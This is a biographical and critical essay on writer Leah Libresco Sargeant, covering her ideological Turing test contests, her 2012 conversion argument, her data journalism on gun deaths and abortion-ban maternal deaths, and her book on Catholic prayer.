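# Leah Libresco Sargeant: a professional biography

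## Yale, the blog Unequally Yoked and the conversion of 2012

Leah Libresco Sargeant is an American writer on religion, feminism and family policy. She graduated from Yale in 2011 with a degree in political science, became known as an atheist blogger, and in June 2012 told her readers that she was becoming a Catholic. She later worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian start-up that teaches people to reason with fewer biases, and wrote news for the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight. She published two books on Catholic practice, in 2015 and 2018, started the newsletter *Other Feminisms* in 2020, and published *The Dignity of Dependence*, a feminist manifesto, in 2025. *The Connector*, a profile of her by Brad East, lists her current job as senior analyst of social policy at the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington. She published her earlier work, including both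 books on Catholic practice, as Leah Libresco.

Her parents were atheists and college professors. Her mother was Jewish, and her father came from a Catholic family. Most of the people she knew on Long Island were non-religious Jews. In a 2015 interview with America, a Jesuit magazine, she recalled a classmate in European history asking whether Lutherans still existed. Atheism was not much of an identity for her then, any more than disbelief in UFOs would be. Her knowledge of Christianity came from political television.

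Sargeant arrived at Yale in 2007 and joined the Yale Political Union, a debating society whose members argued only for positions they held, not for sides assigned to them. They kept score by counting conversions, whether someone gave up Ayn Rand's Objectivism or came to believe in God, and they honored members for admitting they were wrong as much as for persuading an opponent to do so. There Sargeant met clever Christians for the first time, many of them Catholic or Orthodox. The atheist books she had read were little use in debating them because the authors had argued against American fundamentalist Protestants, so she read what her opponents recommended.

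Premier Christianity's *Why this prominent atheist blogger converted to Christianity* describes the blog's theme as Libresco's running argument with the Catholic she was dating. The name, *Unequally Yoked*, comes from Paul's warning to Christians against being yoked together with unbelievers, and the early tagline described a geeky atheist picking fights with her Catholic boyfriend. In July 2011 the blog still had its own web address. By May 2012, when The Jesuit Post's *Could You Pass for a Computer?* (2012) recommended it, it was on the atheist channel of Patheos, a large site that hosts bloggers of many religions and none. The tagline no longer mentioned her boyfriend and said she picked fights "in good faith." In June 2012 the blog moved to the Catholic channel, where she wrote it until 2017.

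### The ideological Turing test

Apart from the conversion, the blog is best remembered for a contest based on an idea of Bryan Caplan's. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian economist, replied on Econlib (2011) that this claim could be tested. Alan Turing's test asks whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. An ideological Turing test would ask whether a person can pass for a believer in a view he rejects. Caplan proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who the impostor was. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more people than Krugman. He also drew a bolder inference, that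 a position is less likely to be right if people who can state it correctly still reject it.

Krugman never took part, but Sargeant did. In her *Guestblogging Challenge*, she quoted her last column for the Yale Daily News, in which she described imitating opponents as a way to check that she understood what she was rejecting. She asked for a Christian blogger to debate and added that she was no great authority on atheism and that a win for either side would prove nothing.

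She ended up with fifteen contestants. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, set out the rules in July 2011. Every contestant, whatever their beliefs, answered four questions as an atheist and then four as a Christian. Readers saw the answers without names and voted on which were sincere, with a prize for the best impostor on each side. Answering as atheists, contestants first gave their best reason for being an atheist. Answering as Christians, they gave their best reason for being a Christian and explained what would make them stop believing in God, why they accepted their own tradition's claims over those of others, and how they read the Bible.

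In July 2011, the year before her conversion, Sargeant entered her own contest with sham answers written as a convert to Catholicism. *Christian Answer #5* (2011) already based the case for Christianity on morality. It argued that human beings fall short of what they ought to be, and that Christianity explains the shortfall and supplies the standard. Asked what would disprove the faith, she compared the request to asking for a test of whether vengeance is wrong.

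She scored each vote from zero ("Atheist") to three ("Christian") and reported the results in *Christian Round Winners*. Among the 93 Christian judges, only two entries averaged above two, her threshold for a definite Christian. One was by Kat, a Christian whom 76% of them believed. The other was by Sargeant, who convinced 78% but came second on average score because more judges were sure of Kat. Two atheists convinced only 23% and 27%. No entry reached the threshold among the 85 atheist judges, who rated Sargeant's the most Christian.

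Averaging her published percentages by group makes the judges look worse. The averages exclude one contestant, whom she listed as both atheist and Christian.

| Judges | Average share convinced by the eight Christians | Average share convinced by the six atheists |
|---|---|---|
| 93 Christians | 58.5% | 49.3% |
| 85 atheists | 52.9% | 55.2% |

Christian readers were only slightly able to tell the real entries from the fakes, while atheist readers could not and, if anything, favored the fakes. A commenter on Caplan's original post had made a similar prediction, that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals more easily than conservatives. There were too few entries for a two-point gap to mean much.

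In the atheist round, the Christians persuaded atheist judges better than the real atheists did. A reader who blogged about *Unequally Yoked* in July 2011 thought this might show that atheists understand Christianity less well than Christians understand atheism, but he warned that selection bias kept the test from being definitive. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, written for the rationalist forum LessWrong, Sargeant attributed the Christians' success to her questions, which had been dull and easy to guess. She also found that judges relied on bad clues. One Catholic easily passed as an atheist, largely because he liked the webcomic *SMBC*, which atheist judges thought no Christian would enjoy.

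For 2012 she cut the list to three stranger, harder questions, asking contestants when they had deferred to their system over their intuitions, whose moral judgment they trusted above their own, and which works of art captured how they saw life. Entry numbers in the answer key, *Pencils Down, Masks Off* (2012), suggest that at least thirteen people took part. This time the Christian judges did much better. In her 2012 post on the Christian round, the top three were all sincere Christians: Eve Tushnet with 88%, then contestants she named as Elliot and Gilbert with 86% and 85%. Only two atheists passed, with 68% and 60%, and the next scored 38%. Elliot and Gilbert had also finished in the top three of the atheist round, where they were pretending to be atheists.

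One of the atheists who failed, at 32%, had written *Christian Answer #1* (2012). Writing as a Christian, he named the Bible as the work of art that moved him, apologized for being trite, and called Christianity "a truth-telling thing." Both groups of judges still identified him as an atheist. Sargeant later used the phrase "truth-telling thing," which is close to G. K. Chesterton's wording, when she explained to East why she had joined the Church.

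Sargeant openly discussed the limits of the voting as a measure. In *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012), she reported that each entry had its own survey, so the number of judges fell steeply as people tired of reading. Turnout also depended on which bloggers sent their readers over; in 2011 she was lucky to get a link from the columnist Andrew Sullivan. The judges were volunteers from particular parts of the internet, and they had their own ideas of what a Christian was like. Two real Christians scored 35% and 21% in 2012, and she wondered whether her Christian readers were too conservative to recognize them.

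Another problem is that judges can spot an impostor by jargon without learning whether the writer understands the other side's case. The reader who wrote up the 2011 round found slips of idiom in an atheist's entry that had convinced only 23% of Christians, such as "our Lord and our Savior" where a churchgoer would drop the second "our." Sargeant tried to word her questions so that in-group vocabulary would help less, but some impostors looked it up. Caplan wrote on Econlib that when he voted, he took mentions of obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist and dwelling on the problem of evil as a sign of a fake. He would not claim more than 80% certainty about any entry.

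A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that honest contestants also want to be believed, so they may write what a typical Christian would say instead of what they think. An atheist then has to imitate only a Christian who is acting typical, which is easier. Sargeant replied that she had told everyone to be honest when answering for their own side, but instructions may not be enough. Tushnet, who won, wrote on Patheos that she disliked both of her entries and had found it hard to write about things so important to her without her usual examples and language. Sargeant also suggested asking about a side topic, such as how a couple should decide whether to marry.

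Another commenter disputed Caplan's inference that people who imitate their opponents well are more likely to be right. There are many ways to be wrong, so someone who is right about the climate may not know any one kind of skeptic well enough to impersonate them. Christianity also has a book, rituals and a subculture to imitate, while an ordinary atheist may have none of these. These objections seem correct, and they make the contest weak evidence about who is right, but Sargeant had never used it that way. She claimed on LessWrong that it made her less angry, because she stopped looking for an opponent's weak point and started building a model of how he thought, which she needed his help to do. The percentages neither support nor undermine her claim about how the contest affects players.

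She ran the test again in 2013, by then as a Catholic, and the atheist judges were harder to convince than the Christian ones. According to *Atheist Round Winners* (2013), only six of eleven entries convinced more than half of the atheists, while all but three convinced more than half of the Christians.

### The argument of 18 June 2012

She had been one in private during part of the 2012 contest. In her last post for the Patheos atheist channel, published on 18 June 2012, she explained that she had changed her mind that spring and had then spent a month and a half writing nothing she disagreed with, assuming nobody would notice. Christianity Today's *Atheist Blogger Switches to Patheos Catholic Portal* reported that the post drew more than 700 comments within about a day.

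Her conversion came the night before Palm Sunday, after an alumni debate at Yale. A Christian friend asked where she thought the moral law came from. She answered that it was something like a Platonic form, an abstract object outside the physical world. He asked how people got in touch with it. She could explain this for mathematics but not for morality. People notice what two chairs and two houses have in common, she said, arrive at the number two, and the rest follows. He told her to stop criticizing other people's explanations and guess. She said she supposed morality just loved her, then realized what she had said, asked for a moment to decide whether she believed it, and decided that she did.

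Set out as premises, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Morality is objective. Its truths, like those of mathematics, do not depend on human beings.
2. Human beings know some of these truths, if imperfectly.
3. Something must connect the truths to human minds, and evolutionary accounts of our moral dispositions do not supply the connection.
4. So the connection must come from the other side: morality reaches out to us.
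5. Only a person can do that. So morality is a person, and the usual name for such a person is God.

By her own account, most of her atheist friends first disagreed with her where she asserts that morality is objective, two or three steps before God enters the argument. One of them said the argument would probably work on him if he were a "weird quasi-Platonist virtue ethicist." Anyone who thinks that people create moral rules, by agreement or from sentiment, has no mysterious knowledge to explain. In the post, she reported what followed from her existing belief in objective morality, without arguing for that belief. She said she was surer of it than of anything else in her thinking.

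Someone can also grant that morality is objective but doubt that anyone knows much about it. Evolution strengthens this doubt. If natural selection gave us our moral feelings because they helped our ancestors reproduce, we would have those feelings whether or not they were true.

She briefly discusses two evolutionary accounts, the idea that moral dispositions outcompete selfishness and group selection, and says that such proposals usually rest on a misunderstanding of evolution, moral philosophy or both. She has a point, since an account of why cooperative apes left more offspring does not explain how anyone found out that cruelty is wrong. But she does not consider a better naturalistic reply. Natural selection produced a general ability to reason, which people have taken far beyond their ancestors' needs, to number theory for example. A critic can ask why the same ability could not also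 explain moral knowledge. The critic could even adapt her example of chairs and houses, and say that we learn what betrayal is by noticing what two betrayals share. She could answer that seeing what they share is not yet seeing that it is wrong, and on this point the two sides are at an impasse.

The weakest step, though, is her conclusion that morality is a person. She reached it by ruling out one family of rival explanations, and having no explanation (she told her friend she had "bupkis") is not evidence for any particular one. Even if some mind does give us our moral knowledge, it could be a God who made creatures able to recognize moral truths, without being identical to those truths. It is also not obvious that her conclusion solves the puzzle of how we know moral truths. A morality that loves us has a motive for making itself known, but how it does so is about as obscure as how an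 abstract form would do so.

In the post, she explained her move from belief in God to Catholicism in one sentence: one religion seemed the most promising way to reach back to God. Deists, Jews and Muslims could accept all five steps of her argument without changing their religion. A LessWrong commenter who admired her essay on the Turing test but was dismayed by its author expressed the common reaction: "Catholicism? Really? Out of all the options available?" She partly answered this in the post, writing that much of the evidence for Christianity had seemed compelling only if she first assumed some kind of God, and that the moral argument now gave her that assumption. She did not list the evidence. She later told East that the Church's least attractive teachings had turned out to be true when she examined them, and compared meeting Catholicism to reading a well-made fantasy novel that holds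 together, except that in this case you can go there. Coherence alone is a weak reason to believe, and the best objection to it is in her own sham entry of 2011: "It only takes imagination, not truth, to explain all known data points."

Another LessWrong commenter attributed her conversion to cultural influence, arguing that people copy the culture they are immersed in and that she had been immersed in Catholicism for years. Perhaps she would not have converted otherwise, but her childhood atheism may also have come from her surroundings, and neither influence would settle whether the belief is true.

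### Virtue ethics, Gnosticism and Pelagianism

Her choice of Catholicism looks less arbitrary given the moral theory she held while still an atheist, virtue ethics, which asks what kind of person one's choices make one become. Where a utilitarian would judge a lie by how much happiness it produces, a virtue ethicist also asks what telling it, even if it is useful, will do to the liar. In the America interview she described the aim as "not to do good, but to become good," and said that working out what the theory implied had led her to the Catholic faith. As she saw it, the Church wants people to become like Christ, not only to get the right answers. In the conversion post she complained that the moral philosophers she found most helpful, including Alasdair MacIntyre, kept turning out to have become Catholics.

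The implication is weaker than she suggested. Aristotle developed a full account of the virtues without Christianity, and many modern philosophers do the same. But virtue ethics does need some idea of what a human being is for. An atheist who thinks the universe has no purposes has to find that idea somewhere, and Catholicism offered her one that was already worked out.

Her two biggest obstacles were the heresies that she said tempted her most. One was Gnosticism, by which she meant the belief that the mind is the real self and the body a mere tool or burden. Since childhood she had thought of her body as something that carried her mind around and that she had to keep in repair, and she would not have minded swapping it for a robotic one. Her friends teased her about a transhumanism that seemed to rest on dualism. She never claims to have refuted the view. But she saw that she could not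 be both a Gnostic and a Catholic, since Catholics hold that God made bodies part of who we are and took one himself, and she was more confident of Catholicism. She then took up baking, because putting more work into food than refueling requires was the most anti-Gnostic thing she could think of at short notice. Cracking eggs disgusted her, and she counted that in baking's favor.

Pelagianism is the belief, condemned by the Catholic Church, that people can make themselves good without God's help. Mercy troubled Libresco because it looked to her like a way of cheating at morality. She compared herself to Inspector Javert, the policeman in *Les Misérables*, who would rather face judgment on his own merits than depend on anybody. Her resistance eased when she asked herself why she assumed that God or other people would be annoyed when she needed help, since she did not despise others for needing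 it.

When she announced her decision, she told her readers that she was still confused about the Church's teaching on homosexuality and still bad at accepting gifts, and that she had started classes for converts at a parish in Washington. She entered the Church in November 2012 and took Augustine as her confirmation saint. Before his own conversion, he had followed the Manichees, another sect that distrusted the body, and she thought it sensible to pick someone who had left such beliefs behind.

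## Statistics, data journalism and three disputed articles

Sargeant was already earning her living from statistics when she became a Catholic. In a post on Patheos, *Go West, Young Woman!* (2013), she wrote that since college she had worked on bank reform at a policy and lobbying shop in Washington, as "the stats maven for the team." She did not name her employer because she did not want search engines to link the job with the blog. The employer was probably the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large policy nonprofit, but the evidence is thin. An unsigned profile on me.sh lists her as a former research associate there.

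East dates her move to the West Coast to her graduation in 2011, but the post shows that she moved in February 2013, to join what she called an "education-y kinda start-up-y, non-profit" in Berkeley. This was the Center for Applied Rationality. She already knew people in its circle. In July 2012, a month after announcing her conversion, she wrote on Patheos that she was in California for a rationality camp with the people behind LessWrong.

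Those people belonged to the rationalist community, a loose, largely online movement with its strongest ties in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to reason better by correcting cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in human judgment. Many also support effective altruism, whose followers try to calculate where donations will do the most good and give accordingly. East describes the rationalist movement as utilitarian and cold in manner, so a Catholic who preferred virtue ethics was an odd recruit. But the Yale debaters had also honored people for changing their minds, and her new job involved a lot of teaching. She said she liked work that felt like "translation," working out where a research finding mattered in ordinary life. She joked that her dream job would come with a "Methodology Cop" badge and permission to kick in doors.

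Bayes' rule is one of the movement's favorite tools. Julia Galef, the Center's president and co-founder, described it on the podcast You Are Not So Smart as a simple theorem from probability. The rule specifies how much new evidence should change one's confidence in a belief.

By February 2014 Sargeant had a job at The American Conservative, a political magazine. That month the organizers of CPAC, the main annual conference of American conservatives, threw out American Atheists less than a day after the group announced it would have a booth. She told her Patheos readers that she had interviewed the group's president, Dave Silverman, for her day job. She later covered the conference on a press pass. Ave Maria Press, which published her first book, describes her as a statistician in Washington and a former editorial assistant at the magazine. She was a news writer at FiveThirtyEight by April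 2015, though it is uncertain when she changed jobs.

### FiveThirtyEight and the arithmetic of screening

She wrote quickly and on varied subjects. Her 2015 roundup for Patheos, *Running the numbers on smokers, migrants, cancer, and drones*, collected four pieces from a single week. In one she asked how many civilians American drone strikes had killed. The government kept its figures secret. Independent groups relied on news organizations, which relied on local freelancers, who sometimes sent another person to talk to witnesses. Estimates ranged from 156 to 960. She concluded that the total had just risen by two, but that nobody knew what it was.

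A new ban on smoking in New Orleans bars prompted another piece. She used a database of state and local laws from the campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights to check whether other cities could do the same. Cities in 13 states could not, because state law stopped them from adding stricter rules. Louisiana had lifted a similar restriction when it passed its statewide smoking law.

She also wrote about migrants at sea, who could hope for rescue if they were in enough danger but risked being turned back if they made a safer crossing.

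The fourth piece was about a cheap new test for BRCA mutations, inherited changes that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The company selling it required a doctor's order for each test. Sargeant pointed out that many of those doctors would be going against the American Academy of Family Physicians and the United States Preventive Services Task Force, which both recommended not testing women with no family history of these cancers.

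It can seem strange to advise people against a cheap and accurate test. Part of the reason is arithmetic, and prenatal screening shows it well. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no actual test. Suppose that a condition affects 1 in 1,000 pregnancies, that the test detects 99% of affected pregnancies, and that it wrongly flags 1% of unaffected ones. Among 100,000 pregnant women:

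- 100 carry an affected child, and 99 of them test positive.
- 99,900 do not, and 999 of them test positive anyway.

That makes 1,098 positive results, of which only 99 are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

P(affected | positive) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

So a woman with a positive result has about a 9% chance of carrying an affected child, even though the test is right 99% of the time. If the condition affected 1 in 100 pregnancies, her chance would be 50%. She needs to know how common the condition is among women like her, and she needs a diagnostic test before making any decision, especially about ending the pregnancy.

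### Gun control

On 3 October 2017, two days after a gunman fired on a concert crowd in Las Vegas, The Washington Post published her article *I used to think gun control was the answer*. It drew more than 10,000 comments. She had left FiveThirtyEight by then, but she based her argument on a project there, for which she and her colleagues spent three months studying the roughly 33,000 gun deaths in the United States each year. She wrote that before the project she had wanted to ban assault weapons, restrict silencers and reduce magazine sizes, but that the case for those policies "crumbled when I examined the evidence."

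Her objections were partly practical. "Assault weapon" is a legal category for semi-automatic guns with two or more listed features, such as a folding stock or a pistol grip, and a hobbyist can add those features at home. A rifle with a silencer is still about as loud as a jackhammer. Limits on magazine size looked a little more promising to her, but a practiced shooter can change magazines very fast.

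She also grouped the deaths by type of victim and asked what might have saved each group. The first two totals below come from applying her fractions to 33,000.

| Group | Deaths a year | Her proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides, the largest share of them older men | About 22,000 | Better access to people who could care for them and get them help |
| Men aged 15 to 34 killed in homicides | About 6,600 | Identify those at risk and connect them with mentors who can calm conflicts |
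| Women murdered, usually in domestic violence | About 1,700 | Have police enforce restraining orders that bar specific men from owning guns |

Mass shootings killed far fewer people than any of these, and she thought few of the popular proposals would help the people in the table. For the young men, she cited a New Orleans plan to use past arrests and weapons seizures to pick out gang members for intervention. She wrote that an algorithm could find them, but someone would have to disarm them "one by one, personally."

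Britain and Australia had both tightened their gun laws sharply, but she found no drop in mass shootings or other gun crime in either country that she could attribute to the buybacks and bans. Mass shootings had been so rare in Australia beforehand that their absence afterward was not clear evidence of success.

She is right that a country that has a mass shooting every year or two can go several years without one by luck. But having so little data also makes it hard to show that a law failed. She wrote that the two countries "didn't prove much" about American policy, which is a much weaker claim than that the case for broad laws crumbled.

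Small effects also matter more when a measure reaches a large group. A law that prevented only 3% of gun suicides would save about 660 lives a year, well over a third of the number of women murdered. Sargeant argued that almost no proposed restriction would make it harder for people who already have guns to use them on themselves. Her argument leaves out people who do not yet have a gun, and she did not discuss waiting periods, licensing or background checks. Her evidence is about bans on types of guns and equipment, so it cannot support a conclusion about gun control in general.

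The RAND Corporation, a research institute that has been reviewing American studies of gun policy since 2018, supports about half of her case. It rates the evidence on whether assault weapon bans reduce mass shootings as inconclusive. But it gives its highest rating to the evidence that child-access prevention laws, which penalize adults who leave guns where children can get them, reduce gun suicides among young people. These laws apply to every household with children and guns, and they reduce suicides, the deaths she had the least hope of preventing.

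She also held her own proposals to a lower standard. She gave no figures for how many deaths mentors, better care for older men or the New Orleans plan had prevented. Some of these programs may well work, but a reader who accepted her standard for the Australian buyback would want the same kind of evidence for them. One of her three proposals, taking guns from men under restraining orders, is itself gun control, though it restricts people instead of equipment.

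### Ectopic pregnancy

In an ectopic pregnancy, a fertilized egg implants outside the uterus, usually in a fallopian tube. The embryo cannot survive, and the mother can bleed to death if the tube bursts. Sargeant had experienced an ectopic pregnancy herself. According to Mere Orthodoxy (2018), a Christian magazine, she had turned down the standard drug treatment because "I am a Catholic and I am a statistician." She noted that half of ectopic pregnancies end safely in a natural miscarriage, and she chose to wait.

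The statistic is less useful than it sounds, for the same reason as in the screening example. The figure of one half is an average over all ectopic pregnancies, but a patient needs the figure for cases like hers. Doctors sometimes agree to wait, mainly when pregnancy hormone levels are low and falling.

She returned to the subject in The New York Times on 4 July 2022, ten days after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade and allowed states to ban abortion. She argued that treating an ectopic pregnancy is, from a pro-life perspective, closer to a very early delivery than to an abortion. A baby delivered at 22 weeks because the mother has eclampsia, a life-threatening complication, may die, and a baby delivered in the first trimester because of an ectopic pregnancy is certain to die. In both cases, she wrote, a pro-life doctor considers the child as much a patient as the mother is. She also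 complained that nobody at the hospital had asked for her baby's name or mentioned support groups for parents after a loss.

Liz Dye wrote a furious reply, *New York Times 'Ectopic Pregnancies' Op-Ed Is Everything You Never Hoped For*, for the left-wing politics site Wonkette. She argued that an embryo with no chance of living is not a patient, and that there was nothing for doctors to debate. She accused Sargeant of using her own loss to confuse the issue while frightened doctors were withholding from other women the care that Sargeant had received. Much of the piece is invective, but the last point was serious, because calling the operation a delivery does not protect a surgeon if a prosecutor disagrees.

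Sargeant had some support on the law as written. *How treatment of ectopic pregnancy fits into post-Roe medical care* (Ramirez Uribe and Diaz Muñoz, 2022), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact days before her essay, reported that the treatment ends a pregnancy but usually differs from an abortion procedure. It also found exceptions in all 18 states expected to ban abortion.

Her comparison with early delivery is weaker. She grants that the ectopic child cannot live, so the comparison has to rest on the doctor's intention, which is to save the mother and not to kill the child. That reasoning fits surgery to remove a damaged tube much better than it fits methotrexate, the usual drug, which stops the embryo's cells from growing. Mere Orthodoxy called the drug treatment "basically a medication abortion" and said it was extremely controversial, though Catholic teaching did not specifically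 forbid it. So an argument meant to separate ectopic care from abortion would class one of the two standard treatments as abortion, or at best leave its status unclear.

Since 2022, the practical trouble has come earlier, at diagnosis. In 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, described how an early pregnancy may not show on an ultrasound. It could be ectopic, a miscarriage, or a healthy pregnancy too small to see. An exception for ectopic pregnancy does little to reassure a doctor who cannot yet prove that the pregnancy is ectopic, and waiting for proof raises the risk of a rupture. Leitaea Lowrimore, an Oklahoma woman, is suing to block Arkansas's abortion ban. She says in her lawsuit that hospitals in the two states failed to treat her over the course of a week, and that one doctor told her intervening could get him "10 years in the poky." A hospital in Kansas, where abortion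 is legal, gave her methotrexate within hours.

In federal data, ProPublica also counted almost 200 women who died after ectopic pregnancies from 2020 to 2025, compared with about 100 in the previous six years. The rise was much steeper in states with bans. In Texas, 310 more ectopic patients suffered substantial blood loss in 2023 and 2024 than in 2018 and 2019, an increase of about 29%.

These figures cannot show how much of the harm the bans caused. The increase began during the pandemic, before most bans took effect, and deaths rose nationwide. Nobody tracks how many ectopic pregnancies occur, so the condition may have become more common. States with bans also tended to have worse maternal health before the bans. The experts ProPublica consulted said that bans alone could not explain the national rise, but that any investigation should include the delays in care.

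### Deaths under abortion bans

In January 2025, the conservative magazine Commonplace published Sargeant's article "Pro-Life Laws Didn't Kill These Women." ProPublica had reported on several women who died in states with abortion bans, and their deaths had become an issue in the 2024 election. On an American Compass podcast about the article, *The Truth About Pro-Life Laws with Leah Sargeant*, she and the host, Oren Cass, blamed poor maternal health care and argued that misleading reporting was putting mothers in danger.

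She set out her reasoning in *Do abortion bans inevitably kill women?* (Demsas and Sargeant, 2026), a written debate with Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of the online magazine The Argument. Sargeant writes that every state ban exempts miscarriage and that Georgia's lets doctors act in a medical emergency. She argues that if the law allowed the treatment a woman needed, whoever failed to give it is at fault, and she reads the cases as "bad doctors hiding behind abortion bans." Her main example is Nevaeh Crain, who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when she was six months pregnant in Texas. Sargeant argues that the ban did not stop doctors from delivering Crain's baby and that no ban required anyone to discharge her. She adds that one of Crain's doctors had been giving substandard care before the ban existed.

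Besides individual doctors, Sargeant faults hospitals that refuse to give their staff written guidance, and she wants more prosecutions of those that turn away poor patients in breach of federal emergency-care law. She also blames abortion-rights advocates for opposing any exemption. Sarah Osmundson, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy who supports abortion rights, wanted to work with pro-lifers on making Tennessee's exemptions clearer, but her own allies stonewalled her. Sargeant thinks the law already covers previable rupture of membranes, when the waters break too early for the baby to survive, but she would like more states to name it explicitly because a stable patient can deteriorate quickly.

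Demsas answered that people routinely stay well within the law when the penalty for breaking it is severe. If doctors could remove an appendix only to save the patient's life, she argued, patients would wait longer and some would not get the operation. A pregnant woman deciding whether she is safe has little reason to care whether the legislature or the hospital's lawyers caused the delay. Demsas also argued that a law is bad if it is safe only when very good doctors apply it, since no state can make every doctor competent.

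This account of the cause seems better to me, though Sargeant may still be right about who deserves blame. A death can have two necessary causes. A patient might have survived with a better doctor despite the ban, or with the same mediocre doctor if there had been no ban.

Josseli Barnica's case is hard to classify. Barnica was 28 and miscarrying in a Texas hospital. Her husband told ProPublica, in an account that Outside the Beltway quoted, what she had heard from the staff: an abortion would be a crime, so they could not step in while the fetus still had a heartbeat. She waited 40 hours and died of an infection three days after delivering. If the staff did wait for that reason, then on Sargeant's reading of the exemptions, they waited because they misunderstood the ban.

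Medical reviewers in Georgia examined two of the other deaths. Amber Thurman died there in 2022. ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) recounted that the state's maternal mortality committee judged her death preventable and blamed a delay in care, a finding that fits either side's explanation of the delay. Candi Miller's death is harder for Sargeant to explain. Miller, a 41-year-old mother of three, ordered abortion pills online, had complications and did not see a doctor. Her family told the coroner that she stayed away "due to the current legislation," and ProPublica reported that the committee counted the ban as a factor. Sargeant cannot blame Miller's death on a doctor who used the law as an excuse, which leaves her the argument that misinformation frightens women away from care that the law permits.

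A similar argument came up over Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman from Florida who waited hours for treatment of an ectopic pregnancy in May 2024 while staff worried about losing their licenses or going to jail. She showed them the law on her phone. In *Republican Congresswoman Struggles to Get Her Ectopic Pregnancy Treated, Blames Pro-Abortion 'Fearmongering'*, Schultz (2025) sided with Cammack and cited Sargeant's work in support. But Schultz also reports that Florida's ban had taken effect that same month and that the state's health agency did not clarify until September that the ban allowed ectopic treatment, so hospital staff in May had reason to be nervous even without activists.

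Sargeant tells Demsas that Georgia doctors must be treating these emergencies, or there would be many women in crisis. That is a claim about rates, which her training suggests are a better test than individual cases that can be argued either way. ProPublica measured one such rate in Texas, using hospital discharge records it bought for 2017 to 2023. Common Dreams reported that the share of women losing a pregnancy in the second trimester who developed sepsis rose to nearly 5% after the ban, and that dozens more pregnant and postpartum women died in Texas hospitals than in the years before the pandemic. More than a dozen maternal health specialists reviewed the findings, according to Mother Jones' *Sepsis, Maternal Deaths Surged in Texas Following Abortion Bans*, and many could see no explanation for the rise in sepsis except the ban.

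Texas had bad doctors before the ban, so bad doctors alone do not explain an increase. The pandemic strained hospitals in the same years, and a comparison with similar states that kept abortion legal would make any inference about the ban much stronger. But Sargeant still has to explain why care got worse when it did, and she argues against the most obvious reason, which is that the ban made doctors hesitate.

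Official reviews may not settle the dispute soon, as ProPublica surveyed 18 states with the most restrictive laws and found their committees years behind in reviewing deaths. By April 2026, Ms. Magazine's *Say Their Names* listed nine women whose deaths it attributed to doctors' fear of prosecution. Texas has tried roughly the remedy Sargeant recommends, passing a law in 2025 to clarify its exceptions and naming ectopic pregnancy among them. The state medical board's training for doctors includes one ectopic case, in which the pregnancy is visible on the ultrasound.

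## Two books on Catholic prayer and community

Sargeant was still at FiveThirtyEight when Ave Maria Press published her first book, *Arriving at Amen: Seven Catholic Prayers That Even I Can Offer*, in May 2015. The book retells her conversion, but most of it covers what followed, when she had reasoned her way to belief in God but did not know how to pray. In a description of the book that ran in Patheos' *Ballroom Dancing, Men Made of Honey, And Other Things Prayer Is Like*, she compared learning to pray to studying a foreign language taught in that language when she could barely form a question. She relied instead on a "creole" of things she already understood.

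### Arriving at Amen

The book has a chapter on each of seven forms of prayer:

- petition, which is asking God for help, for oneself or others, often by way of the saints
- confession, in which a Catholic tells her sins to a priest, who forgives them in God's name and sets a penance, usually a few short prayers
- the examen, a prayerful review of the day
- the rosary, a long series of repeated prayers counted on beads
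- the Divine Office, or Liturgy of the Hours, a cycle of psalms and readings for set times of day
- *lectio divina*, slow and prayerful reading of the Bible
- the Mass

She approached these practices through mathematics, musicals, medicine and whatever else she knew. The Divine Office seemed impossible to fit into a hectic day until she thought of subroutines, the small tasks that a computer program runs before resuming its main one. She used the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with a bad course because of what one has already put into it, to work out why she put off confession. When nothing else came to her, she prayed exasperated lines from Shakespeare.

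Confession became her favorite sacrament. In *Arriving at Amen*, she compares guilt to pain. People born unable to feel pain have to watch for burns that others would notice, and she tries not to explain guilt away because it gives her a similar warning. She used to think her penances were too light to be fair, but came to see them as closer to a thank-you for a present than to the payment of a debt. She also compares confession to *kintsugi*, the Japanese craft of mending broken pots with gold-dusted resin, which leaves the crack visible and makes it beautiful.

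The rosary, the most stereotypically Catholic prayer Sargeant could think of, was harder for her. It usually includes fifty Hail Marys, short prayers to the mother of Jesus, in five sets of ten. During each set, the person praying thinks about an event in the life of Jesus or Mary. Sargeant told America magazine that she kept getting frustrated or self-conscious partway through the beads. She worried whether she was getting enough out of the prayer and thinking hard enough about the events, and she recognized her old Pelagian wish for something she could succeed at.

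Remembering how she had learned to waltz helped Sargeant. She had repeated the basic step many times so that her feet would keep the rhythm no matter what. She dances as a follow, the partner who responds to the other's movements, and a follow does not have to know every step in advance. If she has the basic step and a good connection with her partner, he can lead her through steps she could never manage alone. Sargeant decided that the Hail Marys were her basic step. She could stop trying to produce insights about Christ and Mary, fall into God's rhythm, and be ready to move if he led her.

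On this view, someone who says the rosary's fifty Hail Marys without having a new thought has not failed, just as a dancer has not failed if nothing interesting happens while she practices her basic step. The comparison also gives a reason for the repetition, and it leaves the initiative to God, which Sargeant found difficult.

But a dancer can feel her partner leading. She knows within a beat or so which way he wants her to go, and they both notice if she gets it wrong. Sargeant did not tell America how someone saying the rosary could distinguish God's lead from her own wandering thoughts. The comparison also assumes that God is there to lead, so it can help a doubter understand why believers repeat prayers but gives no reason to think God is leading them.

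The waltz also doesn't explain why the prayer should be this one, since any short phrase would keep a rhythm. But National Catholic Register's *A Pilgrim Learns to Pray* highlights the book's treatment of the rosary as storytelling, in which people place themselves inside the events they are thinking about. Sargeant also writes that a Hail Mary could serve as a "mental circuit breaker" that even an atheist might appreciate. No doubt it could, but that benefit doesn't depend on anyone hearing the prayer.

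She hoped the analogies would help Catholicism make more sense to people who did not practice it, or at least make it "differently confusing."

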